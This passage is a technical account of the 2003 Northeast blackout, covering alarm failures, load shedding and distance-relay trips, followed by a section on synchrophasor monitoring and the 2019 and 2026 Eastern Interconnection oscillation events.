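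More calls followed after Hanna-Juniper tripped. Staff at two power stations reported voltage spikes, and FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania asked whether something had happened near Lake Erie. The operator at Perry said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators now suspected trouble outside their own grid. At 15:36 MISO called about a possible overload. At 15:45 the tree crew reported the contact it had seen but named the wrong line, which the control room could see was still carrying power. At 15:56, when PJM called to warn that Sammis-Star was overloaded, an operator still thought that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

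The control room also contained clues. Several of its paper charts took their data from the failed servers. The paper kept scrolling, but the pens stayed at the last valid reading and drew straight lines, which could be mistaken for a steady grid. In a taped conversation at 15:01, two men mention "flatlining", but the Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the failed charts. One operator's log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but he may have written it later, and there is no sign that he told anyone at the time.

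An operator could explain away any one of these reports as a neighbour's error or a local fault, but it was much harder to explain away all of them. Hardly anyone had heard them all. The voltage operator worked across the hall from the transmission line operators. They kept separate handwritten logs, rarely passed on what callers had told them and had no routine for briefing the next shift. FirstEnergy had trained them mainly on the job, without a simulator, and none of them had been through a major disturbance there.

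### Where the good data was

Although the alarm program had stalled, the rest of FirstEnergy's system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO, AEP and PJM. Operators could have found the tripped lines by opening the right display, but the system had a great many displays, and the control room had no wall map showing the state of the whole grid. FirstEnergy also had contingency analysis software, which staff were supposed to run by hand when in doubt. It was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it.

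AEP came closest to a correct diagnosis. At about 15:33 its contingency analysis showed that Star-South Canton would overload if Sammis-Star tripped, so it asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in scheduled power transfers. Most such cuts were 25 to 50 MW, so staff checked why AEP needed so much, and Star-South Canton tripped before they had finished. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to come into effect, and this one would have achieved little anyway because the line was mainly carrying power for local customers. The overload would have continued unless FirstEnergy disconnected some of them.

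The companies also used different limits for Sammis-Star. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA), while MISO, PJM and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have been within FirstEnergy's limit but above the emergency rating used by the other three. PJM and MISO also had different figures for the actual flow. NERC found that they had no effective procedure for handling a problem that one of them noticed in the other's territory.

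### Cutting off customers in time

The Task Force simulated what would have happened if FirstEnergy had disconnected customers around Cleveland and Akron. Disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand just before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have reduced the line's load from 120 to 101 per cent of its rating and raised the voltage at one end from 90.8 to 95.9 per cent of normal. The Task Force concluded that this could have averted the blackout, which interrupted 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much. Alison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the US energy regulator, said that the disturbance would have remained "a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

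NERC estimated that FirstEnergy would have needed to shed 2,000 MW after Star-South Canton was lost, or 2,500 MW after a substation failure at 15:59 took out five more lines. The Task Force's lower figure of 1,500 MW is best taken as a minimum, since it would have left Sammis-Star slightly above its rating. Both investigations found that the necessary amount grew as more lines tripped. Before 15:41, shedding 500 to 1,000 MW might have been enough to save Sammis-Star, although Star-South Canton might still have touched a tree and tripped.

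It is less clear whether FirstEnergy could have done this. It had no automatic scheme for shedding load when lines were overloaded or voltage was low, and it could switch off few customers remotely. Its emergency plan was designed for generation shortages and relied on sending people to operate switches. The shift supervisor told his manager at about 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system. That left 20 minutes to disconnect at least an eighth of the company's load. A working alarm system would have given them up to an hour, which might have been enough.

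### How far the software was to blame

The Task Force sorted the causes of the blackout into four groups: inadequate understanding of the grid, inadequate awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate diagnostic support from reliability coordinators. The second group includes the alarm failure and the computer staff's failure to tell operators about it.

NERC counted only what people and organisations had decided, done or failed to do as causes, so it excluded the failure of the alarm processor itself. The first cause it listed was that FirstEnergy had no system for detecting an alarm failure. Others include the lack of testing after the restart and of another way to see the whole grid. This is a useful way to assign responsibility, because a company can choose to monitor its alarm program even though it can't ensure that the software has no faults.

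NERC also argued that each cause was necessary for the blackout. This is convincing for the trees, because without them the three lines would almost certainly have stayed in service. It is less convincing for the missing alarm monitor. Learning of the alarm failure at 14:30 would have greatly improved the operators' chances of preventing the blackout, but they would still have had to find the tripped lines on their displays, recognise the danger and disconnect enough customers. Their equipment for disconnecting customers was poor, which NERC lists only among the lesser deficiencies.

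GE argued that the fault had been almost impossible to find. Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it, and doubted that more testing would have helped. The figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If a fault strikes at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is 3. Three million hours without a failure therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above one per million hours. GE had more than 100 customers for this system, and 100 systems running all year accumulate about 880,000 hours, so the record was compatible with almost one such failure a year among them. The record is also weaker evidence about busy afternoons than about quiet nights, because an unusual combination of events and alarms triggered the fault.

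The three million hours also cover only this one fault. FirstEnergy's staff told the Task Force that alarms had failed before, though not in this way, and one operator said that such a failure did not surprise him. FirstEnergy therefore had reason to expect alarm failures and could have prepared for them without knowing their causes. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed software makers for ignoring research on how to build reliable systems, and he may well have been right. FirstEnergy was behind on software updates, but this probably did not cause the failure, because GE discovered the fault only after the blackout and then sent a patch to every customer.

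### Rules for monitoring the alarms

NERC had no legal power to enforce its rules in 2003. Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout* recounts that compliance became mandatory in the United States in June 2007. One of the later standards, NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)*, addresses the kind of silent failure that occurred in Ohio by requiring every reliability coordinator to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its system operators when the alarm processor fails. A companion standard, *TOP-010-1(i)*, places the same duty on transmission operators such as FirstEnergy. In 2003, the automatic pages went only to computer staff, not to the system operators.

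The requirement leaves the design of the monitor to each company. A monitor that only checks whether the alarm program is running would be easy to build, but FirstEnergy's program passed that test at 15:08 while it was frozen. A company with such a monitor might not discover the weakness until its own alarms stalled.

Control rooms still lose their monitoring fairly often. NERC counts cases in which a control centre loses enough monitoring or control to impair its decisions for at least 30 continuous minutes (definition reproduced in the Texas grid operator's procedures; ERCOT, 2026). NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counted 42 such events involving energy management systems in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. In 27 of them, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. None of the events led to a loss of customers, lines or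 generation.

From 2020 to 2024 the average monitoring outage lasted 77 minutes. NERC puts the systems' availability at 99.992 per cent, or about 42 minutes of outage a year. In Ohio, an hour passed between the first major line trip and the start of the cascade, so an average outage today is long enough for a similar sequence. Operators who know they have lost their monitoring can telephone neighbouring operators, send staff to substations and run the grid more cautiously.

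Software was the largest source of these outages, but staff also caused some during maintenance. One company lost all monitoring and control after it replaced a failed satellite clock and configured the time signal incorrectly.

Backup systems also remain a weak point. Another standard, NERC's *IRO-002-5*, requires reliability coordinators to have redundant monitoring infrastructure, but FirstEnergy had a backup server and it didn't help. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* includes a 2023 case in which a company lost its monitoring when one of a pair of network switches "half failed" and the changeover between its firewalls was incomplete. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes two communication servers that lost contact with each other and both began to act as the main one. Their databases no longer matched, and the company had to restart its energy management system from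 cold. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced another case, titled "SCADA Failover Event".

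## 14 August 2003, 16:05 to 16:13: how protective relays spread the blackout

By 16:05 northern Ohio had lost three major lines, and FirstEnergy's operators, whose alarms had stopped working, had not disconnected any customers. A fourth line, Sammis-Star, tripped at 16:05:57. About seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Protective relays were a major reason the blackout spread so fast. Most of them operated as engineers had set them, but the settings were better suited to individual lines and machines than to a failing grid.

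### What a distance relay measures

A distance relay measures the ratio of voltage to current on a power line, called the apparent impedance, *Z* = *V*/*I*, in ohms. During a short circuit, this is roughly the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault, which grows with distance, hence the relay's name. A 345-kilovolt line has an impedance of roughly 0.6 ohms per mile, so a short circuit 50 miles away gives a reading of about 30 ohms.

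Each end of a line has one, and each relay compares its reading with three zones:

- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and trips without delay.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond. It waits briefly, because a relay cannot tell whether a fault near the far end is just inside the line or just outside it.
- Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits one or two seconds. It is a backup in case the equipment nearer the fault fails to clear it.

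The long reach of zone 3 makes it vulnerable to a false reading. FirstEnergy rated Sammis-Star at 1,310 MVA, which at 345 kilovolts is a current of about 2,190 amperes in each of the three wires. The normal voltage between one wire and the ground is 199 kilovolts. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the current had reached 120 per cent of the rating just before the trip, and the voltage at the Star end was down to 90.8 per cent. The two conditions give

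*Z* = 199,000 ÷ 2,190 ≈ 91 ohms at full rated load,

*Z* = 181,000 ÷ 2,630 ≈ 69 ohms at the overload.

A relay would also measure 69 ohms for a short circuit about 115 miles away. The relay that tripped was at the Sammis end, where the voltage was probably higher, so this calculation illustrates the problem but does not reconstruct the actual reading. NERC puts the load at 130 per cent of the emergency rating, which would lower the result to about 63 ohms.

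Most distance relays also use the angle θ by which the current lags behind the voltage. The lag is large in a short circuit, perhaps 80 degrees, and small under ordinary load. A common design trips when

*Z* < *D* cos(80° − θ),

where *D* is the reach in the direction of a real fault. Suppose *D* is 120 ohms. The relay then trips below 41 ohms if the current lags by 10 degrees, but below 77 ohms if it lags by 30. A reading of 69 ohms is harmless in the first case and trips the line in the second. Reactive power increases the lag, and the reactive flow on Sammis-Star was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day.

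### The trip at 16:05:57

Sammis-Star had no short circuit or major power swing. Its load had risen gradually until the relay's reading entered zone 3. According to NERC, engineers had set this zone to detect a fault on the lower-voltage side of a transformer at Star, in case a breaker there failed. The relay therefore had to reach through the transformer as well as along the line.

Sammis-Star's rating was set by substation equipment rather than by the temperature of its wires, so unlike the three lines before it, it was in no immediate danger of sagging into a tree. The line stayed open after the trip because automatic reclosing does not normally follow a trip by a backup relay.

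### Seven minutes

With Sammis-Star gone, the 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the south-east was closed, and power for Cleveland had to come from other directions.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star trips |
| 16:08:59 to 16:09:06 | Two more 345-kilovolt lines in Ohio trip; the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumps from 200 to 2,300 MW |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:38 | Lines across Michigan trip, and Detroit loses its links to the west and north |
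| 16:10:38.6 | The last major line from Cleveland to Pennsylvania trips; a surge from Ontario into Michigan peaks at 3,700 MW |
| 16:10:39 to 16:10:44 | New York separates from Pennsylvania |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection |
| 16:10:46 to 16:10:54 | New England separates from New York, New York splits in two, and Ontario breaks away from western New York |
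| 16:11:57 | The last lines between Ontario and Michigan trip; most of Ontario shuts down a second later |
| 16:13 | The cascade is essentially over |

For the first three minutes, the grid stabilized after each trip as power shifted to the remaining lines. Then Michigan's west-to-east lines tripped, and Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could draw on distant generators only through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, around Lake Erie. This flow reached 3,700 MW towards Michigan, then reversed to 2,100 MW within about a second. Generators could no longer stay synchronized, and from then on large power swings caused most of the outages.

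Between the loss of the Sammis-Star line and the break with Pennsylvania, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays with similar settings. In Michigan, some of the zone 2 relays reached more than 200 per cent too far and had no deliberate delay. The Task Force says these relays tripped lines after the lines became overloaded, but its simulation shows the lines into the Detroit area from the west and north were not overloaded before they tripped. For those lines, low voltage and the relays' excessive reach presumably mattered more than the current. After the blackout, the company that maintained the relays at Argenta, one of the Michigan substations, cut their setting from 88 to 55 ohms.

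An overloaded line can often keep working for some time before it sags into something. One smaller Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. The Task Force estimates that the major lines might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes each if the relays had not switched them off so soon, and that a delay of 15 minutes to an hour could have given operators or automatic schemes time to disconnect customers. It concludes that the relays greatly enlarged and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it.

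The technical part of this argument is convincing, since the grid remained stable until at least 16:10:38. It is doubtful that people would have used the extra time. FirstEnergy's operators had already let an hour pass, although other control rooms could have seen the overloads spreading into their own territory.

### Where the grid broke

The boundaries of the blackout depended partly on line length. Two of the lines between Pennsylvania and New York are 177 and 207 miles long. At 0.6 ohms per mile, zone 1 would extend to about 85 ohms on the shorter of these, but to only 1 ohm on a two-mile line between Ontario and New York. A power swing is far more likely to bring a relay's reading below 85 ohms than below 1, and zone 1 has no timer, so the long lines tripped almost at once. This helped to shield Pennsylvania, although nobody had chosen this boundary as a good place to divide the grid.

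Denser, higher-voltage networks absorbed the swings better. Quebec almost entirely escaped the blackout because it exchanged power with its neighbours mainly over direct-current links, which did not pass on the frequency swings. These links also kept supplying western New York and New England.

### Load shedding by region

Once the Northeast was on its own, under-frequency load shedding was the main means of matching demand to the remaining generation. It disconnected about 25,600 MW of load across the affected area:

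| Region | Load shed automatically | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 1,883 MW | Cleveland blacked out; most of Toledo soon regained power |
| Michigan | 2,835 MW | Detroit blacked out |
| New York | 10,648 MW | New York City blacked out; about half the load in the western island stayed on |
| Northern New Jersey | 1,324 MW | Became part of the island around New York City, which collapsed |
| Ontario | 7,800 MW | Most of the province blacked out |
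| New England | 1,098 MW | Most of the region stayed on |

New England survived with little load shedding because it started with a surplus of generation and was exporting close to 600 MW to New York. It also lay off the direct path of the surge around Lake Erie. When its links to New York opened, the region and Canada's Maritime Provinces formed an island in which generation and demand nearly matched. Voltage first rose too high, which led relays to disconnect capacitors, and then fell as customers' equipment came back on. Operators still had to start the available fast generators, which they did by 16:16, and disconnect about 505 MW of customer load by 16:40.

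The island around New York City had been importing power. Its frequency fell below 58 Hz, and the automatic scheme shed 7,115 MW, including more than 40 per cent of the load of Consolidated Edison, the city's utility. Generators were tripping at the same time, and rapid voltage changes made the scheme shed less load than its designers had expected. The Task Force thought the island might have recovered if it had formed slowly and with more generation running.

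When Ontario separated from New York, two large hydroelectric stations producing 2,300 MW ended up on the New York side. Ontario was short of power and shed 3,000 MW of load. Western New York had too much power because it had gained the stations and was also shedding load. Its frequency rose to 63.4 Hz, which tripped five nuclear units. Three lines then automatically reconnected the two areas, and Ontario shed another 4,800 MW, but the lines opened again 14 seconds later. Ontario was still sending 2,500 MW to Michigan and Ohio. Its frequency dropped to 56 Hz, and it lost 22,500 MW of load, including Toronto and Ottawa.

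Western New York, with its hydroelectric plants, kept supplying about 5,700 MW of demand. Operators used this island as the starting point for restoring power in New York and Ontario.

### Why the generators tripped

The Task Force divided the generator trips into three periods:

| Period | Generators tripped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From Sammis-Star to the break between Ohio and Pennsylvania | 29 | 6% |
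| As the Northeast separated, to 16:10:45 | 50 | 10% |
| After that | 431 | 84% |

Generator trips can undo load shedding. In the earlier example of an island with 10,000 MW of load and 8,000 MW of generation, shedding 2,100 MW of load removes the shortfall. If generators producing 1,000 MW then trip, the island is 900 MW short and the frequency starts to fall again. Many of the 431 late trips happened during load shedding.

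Disconnecting a generator can be sensible, because it is usually the most expensive machine on the grid and an undamaged one can help to restore power the same evening. But some owners had chosen settings stricter than their machines needed. Some under-voltage relays tripped generators at 90 per cent of normal voltage or higher, although motors do not stall until about 70 per cent. The Task Force recommended a threshold no higher than 80 per cent where such protection was necessary.

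Over-excitation relays, which respond to the ratio of voltage to frequency, tripped 17 generating units. If frequency falls by 5 per cent and voltage by only 2 per cent, this ratio rises by about 3 per cent, so the relay can disconnect a generator while load is being shed to raise the frequency. At least another 17 units shut down after losing a grid connection, in some cases because that connection powered their pumps and cooling equipment.

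Frequency also keeps falling for a fraction of a second after a block of load is disconnected. A relay with too short a delay can trip a generator in that interval, so generator owners and grid operators need to coordinate their settings. Automatic cut-offs for AI agents might need similar coordination if the remaining agents depended on the ones cut off.

The Task Force stresses the generators that tripped before the islands formed, because losing them left less capacity to stabilise the islands. Only 79 of the 510 generators it counted tripped that early, so the later trips probably did more harm, although the count does not reflect the size of the units. Its account of the causes is also incomplete, because owners did not usefully explain why 40 per cent of the generators went offline.

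### Shedding load when voltage falls

Frequency stayed normal while the trouble grew in Ohio, so voltage was a better warning sign. Automatic under-voltage load shedding disconnects blocks of customers if local voltage stays below a threshold, usually between 89 and 92 per cent of normal, for several seconds. These schemes typically disconnect several hundred megawatts of load in total. They were optional in 2003, and Cleveland and Akron had none.

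The Task Force found that such a scheme might have prevented the cascade by shedding the necessary 1,500 MW in time. By 16:09:06, when the East Lima-Fostoria Central line tripped in western Ohio, voltage there was down to 80 per cent. The Task Force's modelling also indicated that a scheme in north-eastern Ohio might have operated by then and removed enough load to reduce or eliminate the overloads that spread the cascade.

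Elsewhere the Task Force says that after 16:05:57 neither operators nor automatic equipment could have limited the cascade. This is hard to reconcile with the second chance, unless it refers only to the equipment in place that day. NERC says more carefully that the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop "with installed protection and controls". The three fairly steady minutes after Sammis-Star were too short for operators to make a telephone call and reach a decision, but long enough for an automatic scheme with a delay of several seconds to act.

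Under-voltage load shedding was probably the best automatic defence available for Ohio that day, but it would have needed settings based on studies of the area's own weaknesses. With voltage at 90.8 per cent, a scheme set at 92 per cent would have started before the Sammis-Star line tripped, but one set at 89 per cent would not have. A scheme of ordinary size might also have shed too little, because the 1,500 MW needed was several times the usual first block of load shed.

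### Separating regions in advance

The Task Force used simulations to examine special protection schemes that would have cut New York's links to the west and south before the surge arrived. It judged them inadvisable because separation can set off swings as damaging as the one it is meant to avoid, and because no event or symptom on 14 August could have triggered the separation in time.

The measurements support the second reason. Until Michigan split, the flows between Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario were well within normal ratings. The great surge began at 16:10:38.6, and the first lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped less than a second later. An earlier swing at 16:09:06, visible at Niagara Falls, grew for several cycles and then died down. A scheme sensitive enough to react to that swing would have cut New York off from its neighbours while the grid there was still secure,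 and would probably do the same after other temporary disturbances.

New Brunswick had a special protection scheme that was supposed to disconnect generators if the line between the Maritimes and New England failed. The surge triggered the scheme although the line was intact, and it disconnected 380 MW of generation.

Some places did benefit from separating. North-western Ontario was saved from the blackout when two lines north of Lake Superior tripped, and Toledo was able to rejoin the Eastern Interconnection after it separated from Cleveland. Relays separated these areas in response to a swing that had already reached them, so these cases don't show that anyone could have picked the right moment beforehand.

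The simulation, which advanced in quarter-cycle steps (240 per second), matched the recordings closely only until 16:10:40. After that, the Task Force relied on hypotheses. It had good evidence that nothing would have given warning before the surge, but weaker evidence about how an island would have fared afterwards. Its objection to planned separation is also specific to this blackout. A grid with one well-studied weak boundary and a clear sign of danger could be a better candidate.

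### The relay loadability rule

A backup relay had also contributed to the north-eastern blackout of November 1965. The relay, in Ontario, opened a line because the load on it exceeded the relay's setting of 375 MW. The operators did not know the setting. The four parallel lines then tripped within 2.5 seconds.

After 2003, NERC's *Project 2010 13 1 Phase 1 of Relay Loadability Transmission* aimed to keep zone 3 and other load-sensitive relays from tripping under heavy load and low voltage when there is no fault. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first version of the rule, PRC-023-1, in its order *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), more than six years after the blackout.

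The rule gives companies a choice of criteria. Under the first criterion in version 6, published by NERC, a line's relays must not operate at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating for the duration closest to four hours. Engineers check this with voltage at 85 per cent of normal and current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. The relays must still detect all faults reliably.

Applied to Sammis-Star with FirstEnergy's rating, the limit is

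*Z* = (0.85 × 199,000) ÷ (1.5 × 2,190) ≈ 51 ohms.

In the earlier example, the relay with a reach of 120 ohms tripped below 77 ohms at this angle, so its owner would have to reduce the reach to about 80 ohms. The overload reading of 69 ohms would then trip the line only if the current lagged by about 50 degrees or more. The shorter reach would weaken backup protection against distant faults, especially those beyond a transformer. The owner may need another safeguard, such as a communication link that trips the remote end when a local breaker fails.

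This arithmetic is good evidence that the rule addresses the way the 2003 blackout spread. Evidence of its effect in practice is much weaker, partly because large cascades are so rare that a period without one doesn't prove much. Electricity Forum's *NERC launches initiative to address outages* reports that protection systems were a causal factor in nearly 45 per cent of the more serious disturbances in 2007. That figure predates FERC's approval of the rule and covers many kinds of failure, so it is only a rough baseline. NERC's *Supplemental Information to the Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* records that NERC later proposed a companion rule for generator relays, PRC-025-1.

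Protection systems were still playing a part in cascades about 18 months after PRC-023-1 was approved. The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012) examines their role in an 11-minute disturbance in the Pacific Southwest.

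## Synchrophasor networks and the Pacific DC Intertie damping controller

The relays that spread the 2003 blackout each acted on measurements from one substation. The control rooms had a wider view, but their readings were seconds old and came mostly from their own territory. Synchrophasors let engineers compare distant parts of a grid at the same instant, many times a second. Utilities use them mainly to inform people, but on the Pacific DC Intertie, engineers connected them to a controller that could change the flow of power by up to 125 MW in either direction.

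### From a waveform to a phasor

The voltage at a point on a 60 Hz grid follows a wave,

*v*(*t*) = √2 *V* cos(2π*f*₀*t* + δ),

where *V* is its effective size, *f*₀ is 60 Hz and δ is its phase angle, meaning how far it runs ahead of a reference wave tied to satellite time. A phasor is the pair of *V* and δ, written as the complex number *V*e^(jδ). To find it, a phasor measurement unit (PMU) samples the wave *N* times in a cycle and computes

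(√2/*N*) Σ *v*(*t*ᵢ) e^(−j2π*f*₀*t*ᵢ).

The multiplication turns each sample into a constant part and a part that oscillates at twice the grid frequency. Over a full cycle the oscillating part adds up to zero, which leaves *V*e^(jδ). Real PMUs also weight the samples and often use several cycles. The result describes a stretch of time, so the PMU has to assign it to one moment. The standard recommends the middle of the stretch, according to *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (Xu and Xu, 2026).

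All PMUs share the same reference, so their angles can be compared. If the grid runs at 59.97 Hz, every angle falls behind the reference by 0.03 × 360 = 10.8 degrees per second, but the differences between places stay the same. Each PMU calculates frequency from how fast its angle changes.

The accuracy of the comparison depends on the clocks. At 60 Hz, a clock error of one microsecond shifts the angle by about 0.02 degrees, and one millisecond shifts it by 21.6 degrees. The international standard for PMUs allows a total error of 1 per cent in steady conditions. If timing were the only source of error, this limit would allow an angle error of 0.57 degrees, or a clock error of 26 microseconds.

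PMUs send their readings to a phasor data concentrator, a computer that sorts them by time stamp. It waits until all the readings for a given instant have arrived or a time limit has passed, then forwards them as a set and marks any that are missing. A longer wait makes the set more complete but adds a delay that hardly matters for a display and can seriously affect an automatic control.

Rajapakse, in *Review of Advancements in Synchrophasor Measurement Applications*, presents a study by CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers. It treats PMUs as a complement to SCADA and not a replacement, because the two differ in coverage and in what they can do:

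| | SCADA | PMUs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical rate | One reading every 2 to 6 seconds | 30 or 60 readings per second |
| Timing | Readings from slightly different moments | Readings stamped with satellite time |
| Angle between distant places | The state estimator calculates it | Direct measurement |
| Coverage | All voltage levels | Mainly the high-voltage grid |
| Commands to equipment | Yes | No |

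### What the angle between two places shows

The power that flows between two points on an alternating-current grid depends on the angle between their voltages. If resistance is small,

*P* = (*V*₁*V*₂/*X*) sin δ,

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the voltages, *X* is the reactance of the path (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is now the difference between the two phase angles. Suppose two regions hold their voltages at 500 kilovolts and share two identical lines of 100 ohms each. Together the lines have a reactance of 50 ohms, so the most they can carry is 500² ÷ 50 = 5,000 MW, at an angle of 90 degrees. One region sends the other 2,000 MW, and then one line trips:

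| | Two lines | One line |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum transfer | 5,000 MW | 2,500 MW |
| Angle at 2,000 MW | 23.6° | 53.1° |
| Extra power per extra degree | 80 MW | 26 MW |

The total flow is the same before and after the trip, but the angle has more than doubled. An operator who watched only the transfer would not notice that the regions have moved much closer to the point where they can no longer stay in step. The stiffness of the connection (last row), which pulls the two groups of generators back together when they swing apart, has dropped by two-thirds.

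An angle also shows that a line is out even if the outage went unrecorded, as one did at MISO in 2003, but it doesn't show which line.

### Networks since 2003

Rajapakse reports a rapid increase in the number of utilities that use PMUs and connect them to their energy management systems. In India, the national operator Grid-India collects synchrophasor data at state, regional and national control centres and shows some of it on its SCADA screens, which helps because separate displays divide an operator's attention. Grid companies in China have also built large networks. In Europe, engineers have used synchrophasor archives to study events such as the oscillations before the 2025 Iberian blackout, and Scotland's grid operator uses the measurements to monitor inertia.

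In western North America, the measurements have corrected some basic beliefs about the grid. Trudnowski (2026), in *Thirty Years after 1996*, recalls that the West had no grid-wide synchronised monitoring at the time of the 1996 blackout, so engineers couldn't measure how each region took part in a swing. They knew of two north-south modes and mostly thought the slower one was more widespread and troublesome. Later measurements showed that the faster one was. They also revealed a previously unknown east-west mode, led by Colorado, at a similar frequency.

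Some of this knowledge comes from deliberate tests. For more than 20 years BPA has regularly sent small signals through the Pacific DC Intertie and switched on a huge resistor at Chief Joseph Dam in Washington State, then measured the grid's response. Engineers compare it with their models, the kind of regular check that western utilities had largely neglected before 1996. Other users check whether wind and solar plants stay connected through brief voltage dips, as grid rules require.

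Control rooms mainly use the data to detect oscillations. A common detector measures how much of the variation in a signal falls within a chosen frequency band and raises an alarm when that share exceeds a threshold. Rajapakse describes oscillation detection as widespread, but no major utility had yet built a complete state estimator that runs on synchrophasors alone.

### January 2019: one faulty connection in Florida

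The forced oscillation of 11 January 2019 began shortly before 3:45 a.m. Eastern time at a gas-fired power station in Florida. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces it to a loose connection in the equipment that measured the voltage of a steam turbine's generator. Because of the faulty measurement, the turbine's control system calculated the generator's electrical output as far lower than it was. The system was designed to keep the turbine from spinning too fast after a sudden loss of load, so it shut the steam valves. The turbine's output dropped, and the apparent mismatch with the generator's output disappeared. A timer then reopened the valves, and the cycle repeated about every four seconds.

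The plant's control system took three power readings and required two to agree, but all three used the same voltage signal, so all three were wrong at once. FirstEnergy's backup server had failed to help in 2003 for much the same reason.

The generator's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough. The swing's frequency of 0.25 Hz nearly matched a natural mode of the Eastern Interconnection, and a generator in Florida can strongly excite that mode. As a result, power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 MW. The matching frequency and the generator's location met two of NERC's three conditions for a strong resonance. The third, poor damping, was absent. After the generator shut down, the remaining swing died away with a damping ratio of 12.9 per cent.

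This was fortunate, because in the simplest model of a swing driven at its natural frequency, the response is proportional to 1/(2ζ), where ζ is the damping ratio. At 3 per cent damping, the grid would have responded about four times as strongly as at 12.9 per cent. The model does not fully explain what happened, since in some places the swings kept growing even though the generator's own oscillation was steady. On one 230-kilovolt bus the voltage swing doubled from 4 to 8 kilovolts, and NERC did not know why.

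Reliability coordinators noticed the oscillation fairly quickly, some from PMUs and some from SCADA or calls from power stations. They had much more trouble finding its source, which most of their software could not locate. Their shared telephone hotline was out of order after an earlier call, so they called one another individually and passed on some wrong information. One organisation took generators off automatic control, which did not stop the swings, and several were considering shutting down large units when the event ended.

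It ended after 18 minutes because the plant's superintendent decided to shut down the turbine. The staff had seen the valves opening and closing but could not work out why, partly because they could not see the most relevant alarm. Grid operators had telephoned the plant several times, but NERC found that the coordinators' efforts had not helped stop the oscillation. They confirmed the source only several hours later.

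The measurements thus showed that something was wrong across half a continent, but not what the people in charge should do about it. NERC recommended better communication, training in what to do and not do during an oscillation, and a shared system for detecting oscillations and locating their sources.

### Finding the source

Resonance can make a distant generator swing more than the faulty one, so the largest swing is not always at the source. Software therefore looks for other evidence, such as which way the oscillation's energy flows or which location leads the others in time. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) describes its tool as combining three methods and giving a confidence rating. The tool doesn't need a PMU at every plant, but engineers may have to install temporary sensors at suspected substations to find the exact source.

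Xu and Xu argue that most existing methods rest on rules of thumb that are hard to justify beyond individual cases. Their method relies on the fact that an oscillation in a phasor is the beat between the grid's 60 Hz wave and a second wave at a nearby frequency. In one wind farm's current, for instance, a component at 63.5 Hz produced an oscillation at 3.5 Hz. A plant that feeds power into the grid at the second frequency is a source. The method is meant for detailed waveform recordings, which few places have, but PMU data gave similar answers for the wind farm and somewhat less accurate ones for a solar farm. In both cases, other investigations had already identified the plant as the source. A real event with many possible sources and no known answer would be a harder test.

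Work on a shared system for the Eastern Interconnection has been slow, and was still at the demonstration stage more than seven years after the 2019 event. NASPI's *ESAMS Update* (2026), from the industry's synchrophasor forum, describes a demonstration that PJM hosted from June 2021 to March 2022. The system analysed PMU data from across the grid and identified which coordinator's territory an oscillation came from. It sent daily reports to seven reliability coordinators and an immediate email when an oscillation exceeded 10 MW. Luo and Chen's *Field Demonstration of Cloud-Based Oscillation Monitoring in the Eastern Interconnection*, presented in April 2026, describes a further trial by PJM and New England's grid operator and gives the 2019 event as its motivation.

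### April 2026: a line out of service

Another oscillation, at 0.22 Hz, spread over a wide area of the Eastern Interconnection on 6 April 2026. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that one line in a region with several solar plants was already out of service when operators disconnected a 500-kilovolt line to work on a switch. This left the plants weakly connected to the rest of the grid, and reactive power and voltage began to oscillate. The swings died away once the line was back in service.

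A first analysis suggests that the solar plants' controls became unstable in combination with the weakened grid. If so, no single device was broken in the way the Florida turbine was. Each plant might have been stable on a stronger grid, and restoring the line was the effective remedy. Software that pointed to one plant as the source would have given operators only part of the explanation.

Several western operators have standing procedures for responding to oscillations by switching in lines or series capacitors, which reduce a line's reactance. The effect depends heavily on which line they choose. In a model of the 1996 western grid, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues removed each of the three California-Oregon lines in turn. Removing either of two lines reduced damping of the north-south mode from 4.8 per cent to about 2 per cent, but removing the third reduced it to −4.1 per cent. Switching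 in lightly loaded lines also raises voltage, which can create a new danger, as it did in Spain in 2025.

### Weaknesses of the measurements

A PMU averages over its window, so it flattens oscillations that are fast compared with the window's length. For a simple window of *T* seconds, the fraction of an oscillation at frequency *f* that remains is

|sin(π*fT*)/(π*fT*)|.

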